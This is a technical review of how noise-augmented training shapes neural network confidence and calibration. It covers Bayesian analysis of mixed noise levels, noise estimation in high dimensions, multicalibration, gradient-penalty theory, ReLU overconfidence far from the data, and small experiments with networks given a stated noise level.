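| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.858 | 0.731 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.881 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.005 |

At x = 0.5 the two noise levels are almost equally likely, and the network's confidence is 0.86, which is too low for σ = 0.5 and too high for σ = 1. An input of x = 3 is strong evidence that σ = 1, because at σ = 0.5 it would be at least four standard deviations from either class mean.

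At each noise level, the errors have the same sign at every x other than zero, so averaging over inputs doesn't cancel them. Mean confidence is 0.919 at σ = 0.5, where accuracy is 0.977, and 0.900 at σ = 1, where accuracy is 0.841. Over the pooled data, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.909, and the network is perfectly calibrated because its output at each x is by construction the share of inputs with that value that belong to the class.

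The pooled guarantee holds only when the noise levels occur in the same proportions as in training. If nine tenths of the inputs after training have σ = 1, mean confidence is 0.902 and accuracy is 0.855.

### Supplying σ as an input

If the network also receives the σ that produced x, nothing is left to average over. The best output is the posterior for that level, and the network is calibrated at each one. Numerical integration gives these mean confidences for the four networks:

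| Network | At σ = 0.5 (accuracy 0.977) | At σ = 1 (accuracy 0.841) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.5 only | 0.977 | 0.958 |
| Trained at 1 only | 0.849 | 0.841 |
| Trained on both, x only | 0.919 | 0.900 |
| Trained on both, x and σ | 0.977 | 0.841 |

All four networks predict the sign of x, so knowing σ improves the confidence and leaves accuracy unchanged. The three networks without σ have nearly the same confidence at both noise levels because a single number contains little evidence about its own noise level. Mixing noise levels in training did not make confidence less sensitive to σ. Without σ, the confidence of the network trained on mixed levels falls by 0.019 between the levels, exactly as much as that of the network trained at 0.5 only.

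### A clean value with σ attached

The result is quite different if the value stays clean and σ is only an extra number beside it. Let s be the stated σ, chosen without regard to the label. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid x,s) = p(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(s\mid x,y)}{p(s\mid x)} = p(y\mid x)$$

because s has the same distribution whichever class the input belongs to. In the two-class example the clean value is exactly +1 or −1, and the right confidence is 1 whether the second number is 0.5 or 5. A network that ignores the second number has found the optimum. The two-input experiment of Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich resembles this case.

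It is reasonable to want a stated margin of error to lower a network's confidence, since the real quantity may differ from the reported one, but the training data must then contain such differences. The network that received both a noisy x and its σ would report 0.9997 for x = 1 with σ = 0.5 and 0.88 with σ = 1, because values of +1 labelled "−1" occurred in its training data, and more often at the higher σ. With clean values they never occur, so cross-entropy does not favour lower confidence at a higher σ.

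### Estimating σ from many pixels

An image gives a network far more evidence about its noise than a single number does. Suppose first that the clean image s is known. Then the mean squared difference estimates the noise variance:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^d (x_i - s_i)^2$$

Each squared difference has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴, so the estimate has a standard deviation of σ²√(2/d) and a relative error of √(2/d). For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so the relative error is 2.6% for the variance and 1.3% for σ. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, derive an error of the same size in a different way. They find that, for a single data point blended with noise in proportion t, the variance of t given the noisy input is about t²/(2d).

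Adding only 20 inputs that contain nothing but noise, at the same σ as x, is enough to change the two-class example. If their mean square is 0.25, the odds in favour of σ = 0.5 are multiplied by about 580, and the network trained on both levels should report a confidence of 0.98 at x = 0.5. If their mean square is 1, the odds in favour of σ = 1 are multiplied by about ten million, and it should report 0.73. In both cases, its best output is nearly the same as that of a network that is given σ. Training on mixed noise therefore need not lead to an averaged answer when the input has many dimensions.

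Sun and colleagues asked why denoisers, networks trained to remove noise, often work without σ as an input. Without σ, the best output is again an average of the best outputs for each noise level, weighted by the probability of each level given the noisy input. If that probability is concentrated on one level, the average hardly differs from the best output when σ is supplied. In a simulation with 15,000 pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, they found that the probability was well concentrated for values of t from 0.1 to 0.9.

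### When the signal hides the noise

A network does not have the clean image, so it must separate the noise from variation in the picture. *The Geometry of Noise* (Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar, 2026) shows geometrically that this is easy when clean data occupy only a few directions, because all the other directions contain only noise. The length of that noise is close to σ√d. For d = 3,072, this is 27.7 at σ = 0.5 and 55.4 at σ = 1, with a spread of less than 1 in both cases, so the noisy inputs at these two levels form thin shells that don't overlap.

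Two toy experiments are consistent with this. Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026), in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, took a mixture of two Gaussians that varies in only two directions and estimated σ from single noisy points by maximum likelihood. The estimates scattered widely when the space had two dimensions and clustered tightly when it had many. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues placed two concentric circles in spaces of 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions and trained generative networks without giving them σ. The samples were diffuse in two dimensions and clean in 128. This second experiment is weaker evidence about σ because it measured sample quality, which also depended on what the network was trained to predict.

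High dimension alone is not enough. Shen (2026), in *A statistical theory for blind denoising*, writes the noisy input as Y = X + √a Z, where X is the clean signal and a is the noise variance σ², and gives the variance of its squared length:

$$\operatorname{Var}\|Y\|^2 = \operatorname{Var}\|X\|^2 + 4a\,\mathbb{E}\|X\|^2 + 2a^2 d$$

Only the last term comes from the noise alone, and it gives the figure of √(2/d). The first term can be much larger. Suppose the mean squared pixel value of clean pictures has a standard deviation of 0.1 across pictures. An estimate of σ² based on overall length then has an error of at least about 0.1, which more pixels would not reduce. That error is a tenth of the true variance at σ = 1, but ten times the true variance at σ = 0.1.

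A better estimator can use structure that the overall length doesn't capture. Shen notes that classical methods look for patches with little texture, where most of the variation is noise. A picture of clothing on a plain black background is an easy case, at least before clipping.

For some signals, no estimator can reliably determine the noise variance. In Shen's construction, the signal itself looks like noise, and its variance per pixel is 0, δ, 2δ and so on up to 9δ, each with probability one tenth. If the noise variance is a, the total variance is one of ten values from a to a + 9δ. If the noise variance is a + δ, the total is one of ten values from a + δ to a + 10δ. Nine of the ten values are the same in both cases, so anyone guessing which of the two noise variances was used would be right at most 55% of the time, however many pixels there are. Close-up photographs of sand or woven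 cloth at unknown contrast might come near this, although real textures usually have correlations between neighbouring pixels that independent noise lacks.

Shen proves how well σ can be estimated between these extremes when the distribution of clean signals is known. Let k be one plus the logarithm of the number of small balls needed to cover all possible clean signals. The best achievable mean squared error, in the worst case over such signals, is of order

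$$\frac{1}{d} + \frac{k^2}{d^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors and constants. The first term dominates while k is below about √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10. Low complexity is sufficient but not necessary. A signal that varies in every direction also permits accurate estimates if its distribution is strongly log-concave, meaning that it has a single peak and falls away at least as fast as some fixed Gaussian. All of this assumes that the signal's distribution is known exactly, and Shen leaves open what happens when a model has to learn it.

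### Calibration within groups

The network trained on both levels was calibrated over the pool and wrong at each level. Work on calibration within groups describes this situation in general. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, divide the expected loss into three parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

Grouping loss measures how far the true probabilities vary among inputs that receive the same score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found it in existing vision and language networks, notably on data that differed from the training data.

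In the two-class example, suppose the pair (x, σ) is the full description of an input and the loss is squared error on the probability of +1. The network trained on both noise levels then has a calibration loss of zero, a grouping loss of 0.005 and an irreducible loss of 0.065. Giving the network σ as an input removes the grouping loss. If x alone is the full description, the grouping loss is already zero, because the network outputs p(y | x). The grouping loss therefore depends on whether σ counts as information the network could have used.

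Multicalibration makes that condition explicit. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) requires predictions to be calibrated on every group in a chosen collection, where a natural choice is the groups that some class of computations can pick out from the input. Noise levels fit this definition only when σ can be computed from x. When membership is merely probable, one can use the version in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024), which replaces yes-or-no groups by functions g(x) between 0 and 1:

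$$\max_{g}\,\max_{v}\;\Big|\sum_t g(x_t)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y_t \in v]\,(\hat y_t - y_t)\Big|$$

Here ŷ is the predicted probability, y is the outcome coded as 0 or 1, and v is an interval of predictions. For noise, a natural choice of g is the probability that σ = 1 given x. The network trained on both levels has zero error by this measure in expectation, for this g and for any other function of x. It is still overconfident on the inputs whose σ was 1, because no function of x can identify those inputs.

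*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network is nearly calibrated overall if no smooth remapping of its output probabilities would lower the loss much, even if the network has not reached the true posterior. This result does not guarantee that ordinary training will calibrate the network at each noise level σ, because the remapping depends only on the output and must treat a 0.86 at low noise and a 0.86 at high noise alike. Correcting calibration at each σ requires a remapping that can also depend on the input.

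*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) deals with corrections of that kind. If c is any function of the input and the prediction with values between −1 and 1, and β is the average of c times the prediction error, y − f(x), then adding βc to the prediction lowers the squared error by at least β². Suppose an image network could compute σ but gave the averaged answers from the example. Correcting its confidence with c = +1 at σ = 0.5 and c = −1 at σ = 1 gives β = 0.059, so the squared error falls by at least about 0.003. A network large enough to contain the correction, and trained to the lowest loss for its size, would leave little of that improvement available.

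However, an improvement of 0.003 is small next to an irreducible loss of 0.065, and a training run that stops early might easily fail to achieve it. Full multicalibration also needs a lot of data, and *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) warns that it becomes practically infeasible with more than a few classes. Checking top-label calibration at a handful of noise levels is a much smaller task.

### When insensitivity is an error

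Confidence that barely changes with the noise level σ can be right or wrong, depending on whether the chance of a correct answer changes with σ and whether σ is supplied to the network or can be estimated from the input.

| Does accuracy change with σ? | Is σ available? | Flat confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Correct, if its level matches accuracy |
| Yes | No, and noise levels in use match those in training | Harmless for pooled decisions |
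| Yes | No, and the levels in use differ | An error the network cannot detect from x |
| Yes | Yes | An error the network could avoid |

Accuracy can stay constant across noise levels when the input is the clean value with σ attached, and also when an image contains so much evidence for its class that the noise does not matter. If the ±1 of the two-class example appears in 25 pixels with independent noise, accuracy is Φ(5/σ), which exceeds 0.999999 at both σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. A confidence near 1 is then right at both levels, even though the network could easily estimate σ.

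"Harmless" here means only that no network that sees just x can have a lower expected loss than the averaged answer, and that someone who accepts or rejects predictions from the same mixture of noise levels gets the error rate that the confidences imply. The error rate on the noisy inputs alone is higher than that. Flat confidence also does no damage if nobody uses it, or if it is used only to rank predictions made at one noise level. In the example, every network's confidence rises with the distance of x from zero, so the ranking within a level is always the same.

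The last row is the relevant one for photographs, because accuracy on them usually falls as σ rises and σ is often easy to estimate. Showing that a network belongs in that row requires its accuracy at each σ and some evidence that the input reveals σ.

### Where the argument stops

The theory above describes the best possible output. Real networks can come close to it in small tasks, though several things can prevent this. In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) found that networks trained only on correct labels, with inputs of varying reliability, approximated the true posterior.

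A model that is too simple can be miscalibrated even over the pool. Logistic regression makes the log-odds a straight line in x, which fits a single noise level, where the slope is 8 or 2. No straight line fits the mixture, because its log-odds have a slope of almost 4 near x = 0 but only about 1.3 between x = 1 and x = 2. Błasiok and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping uniform distributions.

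Finite data cause a subtler problem. The training objective contains the n images in the training set, not the whole population of images. With fresh noise at each step and a single σ, its exact minimum is

$$\hat p(y\mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=y} e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i} e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

which gives most weight to the training images nearest to x. Suppose two CIFAR-10 images differ by 0.1 per pixel in mean square, so that their squared distance is 307. For a noisy copy of the first, the log-odds against the second average 307/(2σ²), which is 614 at σ = 0.5 and still 154 at σ = 1. The perfect fit to the training set therefore reports the hard label with a confidence of practically 1 at both levels. On those images that is correct, since the network can recognise each one through the noise. On new images it is an error if accuracy falls, and the loss on the training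 set gives no warning.

Reusing the same noisy copies makes memorisation even easier. In the two-class example, 16% of the values at σ = 1 lie on the wrong side of zero, and a flexible network can fit each of them with a confidence near 1 in the wrong class. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the poor calibration of earlier image classifiers to this kind of fitting on small data sets, where low training loss no longer meant low test loss. They expect networks trained on very large data sets to be better calibrated.

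The argument is weakest for noise levels outside the training mixture. If the two-class network trained on both levels still follows its formula at σ = 2, its mean confidence rises from 0.900 to 0.927, because more values land far from zero, while its accuracy drops to 0.69. Many noise-only inputs would let a network estimate σ, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the posterior under a two-level mixture must still assign every example to σ = 0.5 or σ = 1. Examples at σ = 2 are assigned to σ = 1, which gives a mean confidence of 0.88, and the assignment switches from one level to the other at about σ = 0.68. Drawing σ from a continuous range removes the switch but not the limit at the top of the range. Beyond that limit, few or no training examples constrain the output, and the network's confidence depends on the shape of the function it has learned.

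## Theory of what noise training does to the learned function

According to theory, training with weak noise flattens a network's output around the training examples, and the network's design constrains the output farther away.

### A penalty on steep responses

Take a network with one input x, output f(x) and target t, and let the loss be half the squared error. Add noise δ with mean zero and variance σ². If δ is small,

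$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \delta f'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 f''(x)$$

Now square the error and average over δ. Terms with a single δ average to zero, and δ² averages to σ²:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x+\delta)-t\big)^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(f-t)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big[f'^2 + (f-t)f''\Big]$$

The first term on the right is the loss on the clean input. The second penalises steep responses in proportion to σ², and when the network has more than one input, f'² becomes the squared length of the gradient. The last term involves curvature and can be negative. Bishop's printed formula gives it half this weight, and he drops it because the best f(x) lies close to the average target at x, so f − t averages to nearly zero there. The remaining f'² term is a Tikhonov penalty, which is a penalty on the size of a function's derivatives. Bishop assumes small noise, a large data set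 and a flexible network. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) gives a version for finite data, in which the curvature term vanishes if the network fits the training points.

Dropping the curvature term moves the minimum even for small σ, because the term is close to zero at the best f but still changes with small changes in f. For example, if the target is cos(ωx) and the inputs are spread evenly, the best output after training with noise is the same wave multiplied by exp(−ω²σ²/2). Minimising the clean loss plus Bishop's penalty multiplies the wave by 1/(1 + ω²σ²) instead. For ω = 1 and σ = 0.2, the factors are 0.980 and 0.962. Both flatten the wave, but the penalty flattens it about twice as much as the noise does.

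For a linear network with squared error, the penalty is exact at every σ because the learned function has no curvature. Noise then has the same effect as adding σ² to the variance of the data in every direction. If the directions are uncorrelated, the weight on a direction with variance v shrinks by the factor v/(v + σ²). At σ = 0.5, a direction with variance 1 keeps 80% of its weight, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 4%. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) finds a related effect in training gradients, where sufficiently strong input noise suppresses some structured components of the data relative to the unstructured bulk.

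### The penalty in a classifier

For a classifier with two classes, let z be the log-odds and p the probability of the first class. With cross-entropy, the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\; p(1-p)\,\|\nabla z\|^2$$

The factor p(1 − p) shrinks the penalty as the network becomes more confident. If the log-odds have a slope of 4, the product p(1 − p)‖∇z‖² is 4 at p = 0.5, 0.31 at p = 0.98 and 0.016 at p = 0.999. The penalty therefore discourages probabilities that change with the input, but not high confidence as such. A network that gives 0.999 to a clean picture of a coat and to all its noisy copies incurs almost no penalty. As long as the network classifies those copies correctly, the loss on the labels also favours high confidence on them.

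### Several noise levels

When training mixes several noise levels, the σ² in the penalty is replaced by its average over those levels, weighted by how often each is used. To second order, the mixture therefore has the same effect as a single noise level equal to the root mean square of its σ values. If σ is uniform on [0, σ_max], the mean of σ² is σ_max²/3, so the equivalent single level is σ_max/√3, or about 0.58σ_max. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis average the same expansion for their consistency loss and get the corresponding coefficient, σ_max²/6.

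The same calculation applies to a list of levels. The five ImageNet-C levels, drawn with equal probability, match a single level of 0.23. If half of every batch stays clean, as in Rusak and colleagues' experiments, the matching level for the whole batch is 0.16.

The next term in the expansion separates mixed from single-level training. If g(x) is the loss as a function of the input, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\, g(x+\delta) \approx g + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} g'' + \frac{\sigma^4}{8} g''''$$

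If σ is uniform on [0, σ_max], the mean of σ⁴ is σ_max⁴/5. A single noise level with the same mean σ² gives σ_max⁴/9, so the fourth-order term is 1.8 times as large in the mixture. The ratio is 1.9 for the five ImageNet-C levels, and 3.8 when half of each batch is clean.

The cosine example shows the effect of this difference. With evenly spread inputs, x contains no information about σ, so the best output under mixed noise is the average of the best outputs at each level. The table gives the height of the learned wave for a target of height 1, with σ_max = 1 and a matched single level of 0.577.

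| ω | Second-order estimate | Single level | Mixed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 6 | −5.00 | 0.002 | 0.21 |

For the slow wave, mixed-noise and single-level training give almost the same function. For the fast waves, the second-order estimate is meaningless, and mixed-noise training preserves much more detail because some of its examples are nearly clean. The two kinds of training are therefore equivalent only for features that are broad compared with the noise.

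### Where the expansion breaks down

For a classifier, the expansion is accurate only when the noise causes a small change in the log-odds, even if σ itself is not small. That change is roughly σ times the slope of the log-odds. In the two-class example with clean values of +1 and −1, the best log-odds for σ = 0.5 are 8x, so the product is 4. The expansion gives a loss of 0.003 for this network, but the true expected loss is 0.060. The expansion becomes less accurate as σ falls, because the best slope is 2/σ² and the product is therefore 2/σ, which grows.

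The expansion fails here because the clean classes do not overlap, so without noise the best log-odds would be infinite. If the clean values of each class had a standard deviation of 1, the best log-odds would have a slope of 2 without noise. Adding noise with σ = 0.2 would lower the slope to 1.92, as the expansion predicts. The class of a clean photograph is usually clear, so a classifier trained on clean photographs is probably closer to the case without overlap.

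A second difficulty is that most image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. At x = −0.1, a ReLU's slope and curvature are both zero, so the expansion predicts that noise has no effect. At σ = 0.5, however, noise often pushes the input above zero, and the average output is 0.15.

*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) examined how well a gradient penalty describes training with Gaussian noise added to the input and to every later layer except the last. The paper derived one penalty per noisy layer and compared the total with the remaining effect of the noise. In networks of six layers with 256 units each, the total penalty was larger than the remaining effect for noise variances from 0.1 to 4. That test covered 250 sets of random starting weights, and a second test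 followed ten networks through their first 100 training steps. Slopes can grow later in training, which neither test would detect.

More persuasively, Camuto and colleagues trained some networks with the noise and others with the penalty instead. At a variance of 0.1, the two groups had similar test losses throughout training. They also showed that the penalty is largest for functions that vary rapidly. When trained to fit a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, networks learned smoother functions with noise than without it.

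Camuto and colleagues conclude that noise also improves calibration. They argue this indirectly, reasoning that smoother networks score lower on measures of complexity and that earlier experiments had linked low complexity to better calibration. They report that networks trained with noise follow this pattern. Their argument concerns overall calibration, not calibration at each σ.

Most later derivations also stop at second order. *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (2011) combines noise with an explicit gradient penalty and analyses the result for weak noise only. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) extends the expansion to impulse noise whose strength changes during training, and obtains terms in both the gradient and the curvature of the loss. The gradient term arises because impulse noise changes the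 average value of a pixel. If each pixel has probability s of turning black or white at random, its average change is s(½ − x), which is zero only for mid-grey. Gaussian noise causes no such average shift before clipping, so the penalty derived for it does not carry over directly to other kinds of noise.

### ReLU networks far from the data

The penalty acts only where training places examples. For inputs much farther away, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general result about ReLU networks. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. The input moves outward along a straight line and, because there are finitely many regions, eventually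 stays in one of them for good. From then on the logits are

$$z_c(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_c\cdot x + a_c$$

where v_c and a_c are constants for that region. The difference between two logits grows in proportion to α unless v_c · x is the same for both classes. For almost every direction, one class therefore pulls ahead of all the others, and confidence tends to 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v_c in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network.

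A network with two inputs and two classes is enough to see this. Let the logits be

$$z_1 = \max(0, x_1), \qquad z_2 = 0.8\,\max(0, x_2)$$

At (1, 1) the logits are 1 and 0.8, and the confidence is 0.55. The confidence rises to 0.88 at (10, 10) and 0.99995 at (50, 50), although the two inputs are still equal. Along the direction (0.8, 1), the confidence stays at 0.5 because the two logits are equal at any distance. It also stays at 0.5 when both inputs are negative, where both logits are zero and the theorem's condition fails.

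As σ grows, the noise outweighs the clean values and moves (x₁, x₂) outward in the same way, but in a random direction. Confidence approaches 1 in three quarters of cases and is 0.5 in the rest, so mean confidence tends to 0.875. Accuracy tends to 0.5 if the classes are equally common, because the input loses all information about the class. Temperature scaling only shifts this overconfidence to higher noise levels, since the logits still grow without limit after division by τ.

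Linear growth is sometimes correct. In the two-class example, the correct log-odds also grow in proportion to distance when σ is fixed. Linear growth is wrong when the distance comes from a larger σ and the network treats it as evidence for a class.

### Does the theorem apply to noisy images?

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because it assumes that inputs can grow without limit, while pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, clipping to this range cuts the length of the noise at σ = 1 from about 55 to 24, and no σ can raise it above 28. As σ grows, the clipped image approaches a random pattern of 0s and 1s.

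Hein and colleagues also tested ReLU networks on images from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The noise images in the table's third column were scrambled training images or random pixels, blurred and stretched to the full brightness range. For the last two columns, they multiplied random pixels by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence, then clipped the result.

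| Training data | Mean confidence, test images | Mean confidence, noise images | Median factor | Over 95% confident after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The last column shows that bounded inputs can still produce extreme confidence, but these images are unusual. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets 88% of the values to their maximum, so the picture is almost white, and the search selected the factor for high confidence. The third column is closer to ordinary noise, and confidence there is lower than on test images for all four data sets, though far above the 0.1 or 0.01 that would be right for an image containing nothing. Hein and colleagues later trained networks to have low confidence on such images.

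Normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network, can also invalidate the argument. Batch normalisation usually applies fixed averages after training, so each layer stays piecewise linear and the theorem still holds. Layer normalisation divides the values in a layer by their spread, computed separately for each input. Far from the data, doubling the input doubles the divisor too, so the logits level off instead of growing. Confidence then approaches a limit that depends on the direction of the input and could be high or low.

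### Drift towards a constant prediction

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions often moved towards one constant output as inputs became less like the training data. This looks like the opposite of Hein's theorem. The constant was close to the single prediction that would minimise training loss if the network ignored its input. With cross-entropy, that prediction is the share of each class in the training set, so a network trained on ten equally common classes would drift towards a confidence of 0.1.

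The evidence covers eight training data sets of images and text, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. For each test set, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs, and used the classifier's success as a measure of unfamiliarity. They then measured how far the network's predictions were from the constant prediction. For classification networks they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for ten equally common classes is ln 10 minus the entropy of the prediction. It runs from 0 for a uniform prediction to 2.30 for a fully confident one. They calculated the divergence for each input before averaging, since averaging the predictions first could make confident predictions of different classes look uniform.

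In these tests, the distance generally shrank as inputs became less familiar. The CIFAR-10 networks showed this pattern on CIFAR-10-C. In regression networks that output a variance, the variance rose, so the drift was not just a shrinking of all outputs. One text result is weaker evidence because Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified, and confidence is probably lower on misclassified reviews anyway.

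Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to the signal from unfamiliar inputs weakening from layer to layer. Training inputs produce intermediate values that lie mostly in a few directions, and the next layer's weights respond to those same directions. Unfamiliar inputs overlap less with those directions. As their signal weakens, the output comes mainly from the network's biases, constants added at each layer regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues set the signal near the end of the network to zero, the output was close to the best constant prediction. They saw the signal weaken as digits were rotated further and as more noise was added to CIFAR-10 images.

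The pattern has exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced a stronger internal signal, and the classifier's predictions moved away from the constant. When a network estimated age from photographs of faces, its predictions moved towards the constant under Gaussian blur but away from it under impulse noise. The predicted ages rose as the impulse noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the network may have treated uneven texture as wrinkles.

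### What decides between the two patterns

Hein's theorem covers inputs that are lengthened without changing direction, while the theory in Kang's paper covers inputs that stay within a fixed distance of zero but whose internal signals point in directions that the weights ignore. Gaussian noise without clipping both lengthens the input and turns it away from the familiar directions.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has length 14, measured from the average image, and lies within 50 of the 3,072 directions, and that the network responds only to those 50.

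| σ | Length in the 50 directions | Total length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 14.4 | 31.0 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 15.7 | 57.2 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 72.1 | 554 | 0.13 |

Whether a linear layer's signal grows or shrinks with noise would depend on normalisation. Without it, the layer would respond to the second column, and its signal would hardly change at moderate noise and then grow, as in Hein's argument. If the network first divides each input by its total length, the layer responds to the ratio, and its signal shrinks, as Kang and colleagues observed.

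Kang and colleagues compared networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or no normalisation, and the signal weakened in similar ways in all three. Normalisation is therefore not the whole explanation, and the nonlinear layers must also contribute. They cite theory for deep ReLU networks without biases in their hidden layers, in which gradient descent favours weight matrices that respond to very few directions. An input with little component along those directions in any one layer then produces only a small output.

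Training on noise could remove this source of low confidence. Kang and colleagues ran their noise tests on networks trained on images without added noise. After training on many noise levels, a network's layers may respond to clean and noisy images with equally strong signals. Confidence would then stay high throughout the training range, and any drift would begin only beyond it. The exception is training noise strong enough to hide the object, where the network learns to output each class's share of the training images at that noise level. This prediction combines the two theories and is not a result from either paper. Testing it would require measuring accuracy, confidence and the strength of the last layer's signal at each σ, in otherwise identical networks trained with and without noise.

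## Small experiments in which networks ignored a stated noise level

The effect of many training levels on confidence should be easiest to see in a small task where the experimenter gives the network the uncertainty of its input. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich presented such experiments at VISAPP, a computer vision conference, in February 2025. After training on five uncertainty levels, most of their networks stayed confident whatever level they were given. Whether this was a fault depends on what the two input channels contained, and under the design the paper describes, a good network should have ignored the stated uncertainty.

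### Tasks and methods

Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich tested their two-input networks, which take a value in one channel and its uncertainty in the other, on three tasks. The first, Two Moons, is a standard toy data set of points in a plane, in which the two classes form interlocking half circles. Each point has two coordinates, so each channel carries two numbers. The second, Fashion-MNIST, consists of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each picture is 28 by 28 pixels, and the uncertainty channel is an array of the same size. The third is a toy regression problem.

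The networks for the two toy tasks are small and similar in design. The regression network has hidden layers of 10, 10, 20 and 20 units. Each channel first passes through hidden units of its own, and later layers combine the results. The experiments on pictures use an 18-layer residual network, a common type of image classifier.

They compared a plain network against Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect (both kept on after training), Flipout, ensembles and DUQ. DUQ is a single network that learns a central point for each class and scores an input by its distance from those points. Its confidence is a rescaled distance, not a softmax probability, so its ECE is not strictly comparable with the others'. They left DUQ out of the Fashion-MNIST test to save computing time.

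The researchers trained networks at a fixed noise level σ, then raised σ in the uncertainty channel. They expected a network that had learned how input uncertainty affects output uncertainty to become less confident as σ rose, but they suspected in advance that many of the networks would not react.

### Training at one level

On Two Moons, the training level was σ = 0.2 and the test levels ran from 0 to 2.0. In their methods section, however, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich give the training level as 0.5, which would make the highest test level four times the training level instead of ten. Only ensembles and Flipout lost much confidence as σ rose. The plain network became badly miscalibrated, and the other methods lost only a little confidence.

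The plain network's confidence stayed high as σ rose, so it must have become badly miscalibrated because the higher σ led it to make more errors. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich treat unchanged confidence and unchanged ECE together as a sign that a network is ignoring σ. By that test, the plain network was not ignoring σ, because its ECE rose.

On Fashion-MNIST they scaled the pixels to between 0 and 1, trained at σ = 0.1 and tested at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Again ensembles and Flipout lost confidence and the other methods did not. They report these accuracies for the training level:

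| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 98.6% | 88.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 98.7% | 88.7% |
| DropConnect | 98.7% | 87.7% |
| Ensemble | 98.5% | 88.3% |
| Flipout | 95.5% | 85.9% |

With 10,000 test pictures, each test accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the small differences among the first four methods could easily be due to chance. The table gives one value per method and doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. All the networks were about ten points more accurate on the training pictures than on new ones. Most misclassified fewer than 2% of the training pictures, so training gave them few errors from which to learn lower confidence at any σ.

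The ensemble had the largest drop in confidence on Fashion-MNIST, while its ECE hardly varied. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy cannot exceed ECE in either direction. If accuracy stayed at 88.3% and ECE at, say, 0.05, mean confidence could fall only from 0.933 to 0.833. A larger drop would require accuracy to have fallen too. The ensemble's lower confidence would then be at least partly justified, which would support Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich's favourable view of ensembles. Without an accuracy curve, it is unclear whether accuracy fell.

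In the regression task, where the networks were trained at σ = 0.2, dropout and DropConnect predicted a wide spread that did not change with σ, while the spread predicted by ensembles grew with σ. Flipout's predictions also changed with σ, but mostly in their mean. The figure captions partly disagree with this account, since one lists ensembles and dropout as the most sensitive methods and another describes Flipout as barely sensitive. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich conclude that the classification findings also hold for regression, but only the result for ensembles is consistent across the text and both captions.

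### Training at several levels

They tried training at several noise levels only on Two Moons. The paper lists two sets of σ values, one of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and one from 0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.25, and calls both testing levels. But it later discusses training with five values, so the first set is presumably the training set, built up one level at a time, and the second the test set.

On that reading, every test level above 0.8 lay outside the training range. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich still report that adding training levels improved results at test levels above 1.0. Adding levels also made most of the networks insensitive to σ, and with all five, the confidence of most methods barely varied.

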